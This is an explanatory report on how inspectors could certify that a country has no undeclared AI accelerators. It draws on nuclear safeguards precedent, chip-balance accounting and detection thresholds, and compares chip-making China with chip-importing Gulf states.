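# Can a country that makes its own chips be certified free of hidden AI compute?

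## What certifying the absence of hidden AI chips involves

The most capable AI systems run on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators. Proposals for an international agreement to limit AI mostly focus on these processors because somebody has to build, ship and power them, while anyone can copy a program. Under such an agreement, a country would declare its accelerators to an inspectorate and accept limits on their use. The inspectors would monitor the declared accelerators and would also have to convince the other parties that the list was complete. Undeclared compute means accelerators that a country was required to report but did not.

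How hard it is to certify that a country has listed all its AI chips depends a good deal on where it gets them. If it buys every accelerator abroad, the sellers have records of the sales. But a country with its own advanced chip plants, such as China, can make accelerators that no foreign company has a record of selling or shipping.

### Making an accelerator

The word "chip" can mean one piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device with several dies inside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes this in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. An accelerator is the finished device.

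An AI chip begins with a design company, which draws the circuits but usually doesn't own an advanced chip plant. Nvidia dominates outside China. Inside China, Huawei leads with its Ascend line, and Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design accelerators.

The design then goes to a fab, a plant that builds up circuits in layers on round wafers of silicon. Each finished wafer holds many logic dies, the parts that do the computing. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced logic, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. US export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that expose the same wafer several times. SMIC's densest process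 in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin generation.

Die size matters as well as density. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, and yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get bigger because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's Ascend 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 each, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

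Most leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertical stacks of memory dies made in different plants from the processors. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. In China, CXMT and the smaller XMC are just beginning to produce it in quantity. The shortage has already affected Huawei, which appears to use slower, more plentiful memory in one version of its Ascend 950 accelerator. A count of HBM stacks would therefore miss some accelerators.

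Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory into one accelerator, on a base layer dense with wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC dominates this step too, with no rival at comparable scale or yield. Huawei relies on its own packaging partners, and much of its plan for faster accelerators depends on them, because SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about a fifth. The last step is assembling the accelerators into servers. Nvidia puts 72 in a rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 across 16 racks.

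Inspection is awkward because each production step has its own unit. Fab output is counted in wafers and memory plant output in stacks, and there is no accelerator to list until after packaging. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator, so a country with chip plants always holds many unfinished chips. It may also keep a die bank, a store of finished but unpackaged logic dies. The Chinese and foreign supply chains also overlap. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, contained TSMC logic dies and Korean memory.

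Accelerators also differ so much in computing power that a simple count would mislead. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the computing power, on paper, of one Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI divides an accelerator's rated processing power by the H100's and multiplies by the number of units. By this measure, Huawei's expected 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 equal 880,000 H100e. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, which can affect performance considerably. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does arithmetic at roughly half the H100's speed but moves data to and from memory about as fast, so it counts as half an H100 even for work where it might perform more like a whole one. Inspectors would probably track both the number of units, to match accelerators to records, and the H100e, to judge how much a discrepancy matters.

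### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete lists for decades. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state reports its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and leave cameras running. The IAEA calls this system safeguards and defines it as independent verification of the "correctness and the completeness" of what states declare.

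The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* distinguishes between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if the state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and complete if there is no undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the country.

For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors checked whether states' declarations were correct but did little to check whether they were complete. Their legal mandate was wider, since the governments that drafted the standard inspection agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to material the state reported. But in practice the agency drew its conclusions one facility at a time and did not consider undeclared sites. Iraq worked towards a bomb at such sites while inspectors kept visiting its declared ones, and the agency uncovered the programme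 only in 1991. The IAEA has since conceded that the safeguards of that period "had limited capability to deal with the completeness" of declarations.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it reports on more kinds of site, including factories that make enrichment centrifuges, and admits inspectors to nearly any location at short notice. Inspectors can swipe surfaces there for particles of uranium or plutonium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of this strengthened system. Baker also found that the IAEA still learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and has no comprehensive method of its own for finding them. Where a state has not adopted the Protocol, the IAEA vouches only for the material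 the state declared and does not conclude that undeclared facilities are absent.

The nuclear precedent applies only partly to chips. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and inspectors can detect traces of them by wiping surfaces with a cloth. AI accelerators leave no such traces, but they can be counted individually and identified by serial number.

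### Where hidden clusters fit in a verification regime

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to AI and splits verification into four subgoals. Subgoal 1.A is to check that declared work on AI chips ran as declared, and 1.B is to check that this work obeys the rules. Subgoal 2.A is to check that known clusters of chips are not doing undeclared work. Subgoal 2.B is to check that there are no undeclared clusters, either inside a known data centre or elsewhere, including large numbers of chips that one owner has scattered over many places.

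A country that wanted to cheat would go for whichever subgoal gave it the best odds, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation under 1.A, 1.B or 2.A and a 30 percent chance under 2.B. The regime as a whole would then catch a determined violator about 30 percent of the time, and better monitoring of declared chips would not improve that. (The rule of thumb ignores small violations spread over several subgoals, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.)

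Research has not followed that logic. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. Technical papers often explicitly exclude 2.B. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops a way to record the data moving in and out of a cluster, addresses 1.A and 2.A and places undeclared compute outside its scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use are only as effective as the monitoring system's coverage of the total stock, and leaves that coverage to other work. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that much promising technology depends on a chip count that other work has to supply.

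### Why count chips instead of searching for buildings

An inspectorate could look for the data centres that house undeclared clusters, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises focusing more on the chips.

One difficulty is that the worrying clusters may be small. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads the training of one AI system over several sites. A forbidden project that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites with 5,000 each, and a government could afford this even if it raised the project's cost by 30 percent. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Some 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so such a site would hardly stand out. Satellites are better at detecting large sites, though deliberate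 concealment can defeat them there too.

Their next reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with an AI agreement. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centres run a government's classified networks. A state might well refuse to let inspectors into those, and any who got in would only be looking for accelerators.

The remaining reason is that few fabs make the logic for AI chips (fewer than 20, by Scher and Thiergart's count), so recording accelerators as they are made is far easier than finding them later. Scher and Thiergart still want inspectors to watch data-centre construction. The March 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team produced the original report, repeats the advice to track chips first.

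According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's public data, Epoch AI had located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it could trace 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The gap is wide, although the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chip records, because the building survey targeted only large sites and knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. The tracing also worked less well for China, where Epoch AI could link 1.12 million chips to the country but not to a company.

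Of the three arguments, the supply-chain argument is the strongest for a country that imports its chips and the weakest for one that makes them. Scher and Thiergart say that many verification methods work only if secret chip production is infeasible, and they mostly leave it to others to work out how to achieve that. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically sufficient today, but the chokepoints they list (TSMC, the three HBM makers and ASML) are all outside China. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic controls.

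### The chip balance

Counting chips needs a ledger, and nuclear accounting has one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a registry of chips as the counterpart of the accounts that states keep for nuclear material. The central quantity in those accounts is "material unaccounted for", or MUF, which the US Department of Energy's *material unaccounted for* glossary entry defines as

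MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The bracket gives the amount that should be there according to the records, and PE is the amount inspectors find. Some discrepancy is normal in a plant that handles powders or liquids, because every measurement has some error. Where the material consists of separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation.

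The same sum for accelerators is the chip balance:

gap = (opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retired chips) − chips found

Opening stock means the chips and parts the country already held when inspections began. Finished accelerators can be counted individually, so the gap should be zero. An honest country with good records will show no gap, but neither will a dishonest one whose false entries agree with each other, so the balance is no more reliable than the outside evidence for each term.

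In a hypothetical example, two countries each hold 62,000 accelerators and have hidden 10,000 of them, so inspectors find 52,000. The importer buys all its accelerators abroad and conceals the hidden ones by declaring 40,000 imports instead of the actual 50,000. The maker buys some accelerators and produces others in its own fab, and it conceals the hidden ones by declaring production of 30,000 instead of the actual 40,000.

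| | Importer's declaration | Importer, with suppliers' records | Maker's declaration | Maker, with suppliers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| + Imports | 40,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| + Domestic production | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 (no outside record) |
| − Exports | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| − Retired chips | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
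| = Should exist | 52,000 | 62,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Chips found | 52,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Gap | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Both declarations balance, but inspectors can show that the importer's is false by asking its suppliers what they shipped. The suppliers can answer from outside the country. The importer's production figure can also be confirmed without relying on its word, because a country with no fab produces no chips. The maker's suppliers correctly confirm its 10,000 imports, but the false number is its production figure, and only the maker has records that could contradict it.

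The other terms need evidence too. A country could claim to have scrapped accelerators that it moved to a warehouse, so a chip can count as retired only if someone witnessed its destruction. Baker and colleagues propose a chain of custody, in which inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. They expect the main difficulty to be chips that already exist. The importer is again easier to check, because its opening stock consists of earlier imports, which older sales records cover except for smuggled chips. Part of the maker's opening stock came from its own plants before any inspector arrived.

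Inspectors inside the maker's fab could narrow the uncertainty, but tracking a fab's output is more like measuring powder at a processing plant than counting sealed items in a store. Output depends on yield, which varies and which the operator knows better than the inspectors do. If inspectors could estimate the maker's output to within 10 percent, 4,000 of its 40,000 accelerators would still be in doubt.

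Outsiders can partly check a country's accelerator production by tracking the foreign parts it uses. If every accelerator needs imported memory, the memory companies' sales set an upper limit on production. This kind of check has been possible for China, because Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The Chinese company CXMT is expanding its own HBM production, and foreign suppliers have no record of accelerators built with both Chinese logic and Chinese memory.

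## How many hidden chips would matter

Inspectors could not guarantee that a country has no undeclared chips, so a certifier has to decide how large a hidden stock inspections should rule out and how quickly inspectors should detect one. Nuclear inspectors made both decisions decades ago.

### The nuclear standard

Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, it is 25 kilograms of U-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of U-235, because the material would need more enrichment before use in a weapon. These amounts allow for material lost in processing.

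The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for material that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and has the rest of the bomb ready.

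In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA derived its timeliness goals from these estimates. Inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in irradiated fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The agency can relax these goals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. It plans its sampling for a 90 percent chance of detection where it wants a high probability and 20 percent where a low one is enough, and it usually accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5 percent.

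The one-month goal is longer than the seven to ten days a state would need to make plutonium metal into bomb parts, so even the nuclear standard is a compromise between what inspectors would like to know and how often they can visit.

### What a chip equivalent would need

A significant quantity of chips would have to be based on something the parties want to prevent, such as training an AI system above a certain size. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's figures were the same in 2022 as in 2001, but AI has no such constant. In a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

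Chips also differ from plutonium in that using them does not use them up. A hidden accelerator goes on computing until it breaks or somebody finds it, so the damage depends on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run:

chips needed = computation for the forbidden training run ÷ (computation per chip per day × days before detection)

The usual measure of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. An H100 has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP a second at a precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, one H100e delivers about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 960 H100e if the project had one month before detection, 320 if it had three months, and 80 if it had a year. The tradeoff between chips and time is less exact in practice, since a very small cluster may lack the memory for a large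 model and a very large one wastes time on communication. A certification standard therefore needs to specify both the number of hidden chips that matters and the time allowed for detecting them.

The nuclear practice of setting different detection deadlines for different materials would carry over quite well to chips. A finished accelerator is ready for use once it has power and a network. A logic die in a die bank still needs packaging and usually memory, so inspectors would have longer to notice that it was missing, as they do with low-enriched uranium. This matters mainly for countries that make chips, because an importer without a packaging plant could do little with loose dies.

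Inspectors would also have to assume, as the IAEA does for nuclear programs, that the country has finished its preparations, so the hidden building, its power supply and its staff are ready. Chips that the country hid before the agreement took effect could then start work on the agreement's first day.

### The sizes in current proposals

Baker and colleagues aim to verify rules on "large-scale" AI, which they define as work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, a threshold chosen to match the computing power that near-frontier developers use. They argue that a much lower threshold would push inspectors towards checking consumer hardware and would demand more precision than sampling-based methods can offer, because a small violation is hard to tell from statistical noise. They also suggest that the threshold could rise to hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development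 was already close to that scale in early 2025.

If "thousands" means 5,000 H100e, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, that is roughly four times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and three times that used to train gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released later that year (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The biggest developers publish little about their training runs, but the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that 100,000 H100e could perform over the same period gives some idea of the frontier in 2025. The largest runs of 2026 have probably exceeded it.

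The MIRI draft is far stricter. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Hardware of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A cluster of 16 H100e would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Twenty such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in three months.

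The limit of 16 sets how much a country may leave unmonitored, but inspectors don't have to use it as their detection target. Similarly, in nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's broadest conclusion about a state covers all its nuclear material, but the agency plans inspections at each facility to detect the loss of one significant quantity.

A third approach is to tolerate some share of all chips being hidden. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China audit each other's data centres. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, reports in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group assumes that a cheat has the other 1.5 percent and calculates that a secret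 project would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

The number of chips in a 1.5 percent share depends on the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100e, and 1.5 percent of that is 42,000 H100e. Alexander also applies the percentage to existing chips in general, and 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data would be about 300,000.

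| Hidden stock | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match DeepSeek-R1's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft | 16 | 5 × 10^22 | 20 years |
| "Thousands" of chips, taken as 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 23 days |
| 1.5 percent of China's estimated stock | 42,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days |
| "Hundreds of thousands", taken as 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | just over 1 day |

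The largest of these thresholds is more than 6,000 times the smallest, mostly because they serve different goals. Baker and colleagues want to monitor whatever is near the frontier, so their threshold can rise as the frontier advances. Scher and colleagues want to stop the frontier from advancing, so even a training run of last year's size is too large.

### Numbers and percentages

On the day an agreement is signed, a standard of 42,000 H100e and a standard of 1.5 percent are equivalent for China. If China's declared stock then grows tenfold, to 28 million H100e, the percentage standard permits 420,000 hidden H100e, enough for a training run ten times as large. The fixed standard still permits 42,000, but that is only 0.15 percent of the total, so inspectors have to account for the country's chips ten times as precisely as before.

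The two standards also give different results for small countries. In a country with 10,000 H100e, 1.5 percent is 150 H100e, while an allowance of 5,000 would be half of the country's total.

Measuring hidden chips as a percentage makes sense if the main worry is that a secret project will overtake the declared ones. In Plan A, the declared projects keep getting more chips and better models until the mid-2030s, so a fixed hidden stock falls steadily behind. The argument weakens once the scenario reaches its planned pause, because a hidden project could keep improving while the declared ones are stopped. Under a halt like MIRI's, the declared projects don't advance, so the absolute number of hidden chips matters instead.

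To certify that 98.5 percent of the chips have been found, a certifier must know the total. ChinaTalk is confident in the 2.8 million figure only to within an order of magnitude. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had entered China by the end of 2025. That range is about thirty times as wide as the 42,000 that Plan A would leave hidden. Using a fixed number instead of a percentage would not remove the problem, because the chip balance depends on the same total.

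### The tolerable number shrinks

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which lowers the numerator of the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the required computation halves every year. If the right limit is 5,000 H100e today, it will be about 156 in five years. If the national stock also doubles every year, from 2.8 million to about 90 million, the tolerable share falls from one chip in 560 to one in 570,000.

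An allowance set in H100e is a fixed amount of computing power, so the number of physical devices it permits falls as each device gets faster. Baker and colleagues' "thousands of high-end chips" will instead cover more computing power each year, because they avoided tying the definition to current models.

People disagree about how fast the requirement will fall. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a small hidden project would benefit less from published ideas, and the limit could stay higher for longer. Plan A and the MIRI draft both try to slow algorithmic research, partly for this reason. Alexander nonetheless expects verification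 to fail eventually, because once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding enough hardware.

These figures also leave out running a finished model, which can take far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when deployed on a small scale. A country that already had such a model could do harm with a hidden stock of chips too small to train it.

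### Three inspections or seven

Governments can calculate what a given number of hidden chips could do, but not how much risk to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this choice with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect sites on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

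Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, though the two countries had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Technical evidence did limit what either side could reasonably claim. A country could, for example, muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how much this helped a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the test ban could pick the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects the same with AI, where somebody will always be able to describe another way to hide chips and call the agreement unverifiable. Tighter standards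 require more access, which increases governments' fear of espionage and leads them to restrict access again.

Daley writes that "we will not prove the negative." The aim should be to detect cheating that matters early enough to respond. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on the kinds of evasion they will test for, have independent groups repeat the tests, and state the remaining uncertainty openly. This seems right, though incomplete. The IAEA already tolerates a gap in detection, since its goal is to detect the diversion of plutonium metal within one month.

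### When one breach could be decisive

Daley's example is a fairly forgiving agreement, in which both countries keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs. Missing one run would be bad but probably not fatal. Daley acknowledges that a big enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and that the leading country would then have little reason to join.

The same possibility is a reason for countries that did join to set a strict standard. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and one secret test would not have changed that. A hidden AI project that escaped human control, or gave its owner a permanent lead, might leave no chance to correct the mistake. With a 90 percent chance of detection, one such project in ten would go undetected. Scher and colleagues argue for conservative limits because setting them too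 high could do enormous harm. Detecting a project quickly also matters more, because a trained model can be copied and seizing the chips afterwards does not undo the training.

But a threshold as strict as 16 H100e could prevent an agreement. That is about one part in 175,000 of China's estimated stock, and guaranteeing that every hidden cluster of that size is found would require access to almost any room with a power socket. China would surely refuse, as would the United States. If the parties then gave up on an agreement, far larger clusters would go unmonitored.

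A more workable approach is to keep the legal limit low, have inspectors certify that no hidden stock is large enough to defeat the agreement's purpose, and set a date for revising that threshold. For MIRI's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, with detection within three months, the threshold is about 320 H100 equivalents, or one in 9,000 of China's estimated total. For Plan A, it is 42,000, or one in 67.

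## Checking a country that imports all its chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, and neither has an advanced chip plant. They buy most of their accelerators from American companies, under export rules meant mainly to keep the chips away from China. The rules also produce records of who bought which chips, and a certifier could check a country's declaration against those records.

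### The published terms

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses the exports. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have strictly limited the chips that the UAE and most other countries could buy, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. To enforce a national limit, BIS would have needed a running total of each country's purchases, which is the import term of the chip balance.

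The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS now enforces its licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, and for companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The lawyer Wise notes that the requirement applies to those companies wherever they operate. Exporters don't need to apply for a licence to sell to most other buyers, so BIS has no licence file on those sales.

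Also in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI company G42 would build and run with American partners. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion" of chips to forbidden users. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to tighten identity checks on customers.

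The chip numbers reported at the time were unofficial. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL, relied on unnamed sources for its account of the UAE's wider access to chips. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the Gulf deals could cover more than a million accelerators.

In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) recalls that Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

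Even the official number is ambiguous. The word "equivalent" would let a company buy more than 35,000 chips if they were of a weaker type. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two accelerators to an ordinary processor, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 70,000 accelerators.

Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not include the requirements in its statement. The Middle East Institute (2026) has suggested publishing them, and the American Security Project wants BIS to clarify what they should be. BIS did publish its conditions when it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China in January 2026, in the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), exporters must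 identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The two countries' terms diverged in July 2026. BIS announced in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) that some recipients in the UAE no longer need a licence for accelerators: the country's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Everyone else in the UAE still needs one. As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out, BIS has to approve recipients by name, so press reports of licence-free chips for the whole country overstated the change.

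The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS expects both to have become American companies by then. If they have not, they must apply to keep their status. The rule does not limit how many chips they can receive in the meantime, and it sets no reporting or inspection duties specific to them. It is unclear whether the unpublished conditions of November 2025 apply to chips they now buy without a licence.

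### From licence to installation

For a sale that needs a licence, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, how much, and to whom. A certifier would therefore start with the licence files, which should exist for Humain's purchases. For G42, the files end when the exemption begins. BIS expects the July rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year across all the goods it covers, but a single application can cover thousands of accelerators.

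The next step is to identify the end user. Under the UAE rule, a shipment is licence-free only if BIS has approved both the final recipient and every end user. Intermediaries don't need approval. The approved list includes the UAE's armed forces but not state-owned companies or government contractors.

The end user is often hard to identify from public information. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a deployment by Aleria, which is not on the July list. Aleria may have its own licence or work through an approved company, and some of the chips may be outside the UAE, since its expansion includes a data centre in the United States. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest expansion plan are for an American customer that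 Humain has not named. BIS could find out who the customer is, and an international inspectorate would need the right to do the same.

A licence only permits a sale, so the certifier also needs proof of what was shipped. Companies that export from the United States file an electronic declaration and must keep their records for five years. But TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and a server can reach the Gulf without entering the United States. BIS had to order H200s bound for China to pass through an American laboratory. The best evidence is therefore probably the supplier's list of serial numbers, delivery dates and addresses. The public list of approved Emirati companies gives no addresses, and G42 may receive items at any of its addresses in the country.

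An inspector can count chips once they are installed, but until the racks are running, a certifier has to track the crates they arrive in. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts, but that capacity was only entering commissioning in December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

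Once the chips are running, their power use gives a rough check on their number. Humain's plan puts about 27,000 accelerators in 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 accelerators, nearly twice what Commerce authorised for G42 in 2025. The excess doesn't suggest a violation, since American companies can bring their own chips and the July rule removed G42's need for a licence. But a declaration of 20,000 accelerators in buildings drawing 200 megawatts would justify an inspection. The check cannot detect chips in storage, which draw no power.

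### Reports, audits and resale

After the chips are installed, the operator should regularly report which chips it has and where they are. Both Gulf companies accepted reporting requirements in 2025, but outsiders don't know how often they report, or whether they list serial numbers or only totals. Serial numbers matter because a total can stay the same when someone swaps one chip for another.

Inspectors can test the report with a site audit, in which they open racks and compare the serial numbers with the supplier's list. The smaller the hidden stock they need to rule out, the more racks they have to check. Suppose Humain has received 35,000 accelerators and declares that they are all in one place, in about 486 racks of 72. By Nvidia's ratings, each accelerator is worth about 2.5 H100e, so hiding 5,000 H100e would mean moving about 2,000 accelerators, or 28 racks, to another building. Inspectors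 who chose racks at random would have to check 38 to have a 90 percent chance of finding one missing. To hide 320 H100e, the figure that followed from MIRI's ban, the company would need to move only two racks, and inspectors would have to check 332 for the same chance, so many that they might as well check all 486.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that diversion was easy to prevent with a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach. The National (2025) quotes him as saying that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". Its bulk does make two racks hard to remove unnoticed if someone is counting them, but it isn't clear how much counting is done. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and has said it will monitor both companies' compliance. However, the American Security Project reports that the agency lost staff and $20 million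 of its budget in 2025, and the think tank CEPA also considers BIS poorly equipped to enforce security rules in the Gulf.

War has further complicated audits. According to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), the UAE is replacing its plan for a single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Construction of the first buildings still went ahead. More sites require more visits, and a government that fears missile attacks has a legitimate reason to keep their locations secret. The UAE might reasonably insist that few people see an inspectorate's list of addresses, because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

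Resale is the last step. The American rules cover transfers within a country as well as exports, so G42 would need BIS's permission to sell accelerators to an Emirati company not on the list. A certifier would record each approved resale in the ledger and start checking the new owner. Renting out computing time doesn't change the chip balance, because the chips stay where they are, but it matters a great deal to the United States, since a Chinese company could rent chips it is not allowed to buy.

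### Location checks

Between audits, a chip could help to show where it is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine near the server could answer in its place.

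Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is running in. Tang and Tran report that it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips and that Nvidia cannot use it to switch a chip off. Early demonstrations of location checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen but not from Qatar, Bahrain or parts of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Iran. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo see location checks as a way to decide where to look first, for instance when a chip stops reporting or turns up in an unexpected country.

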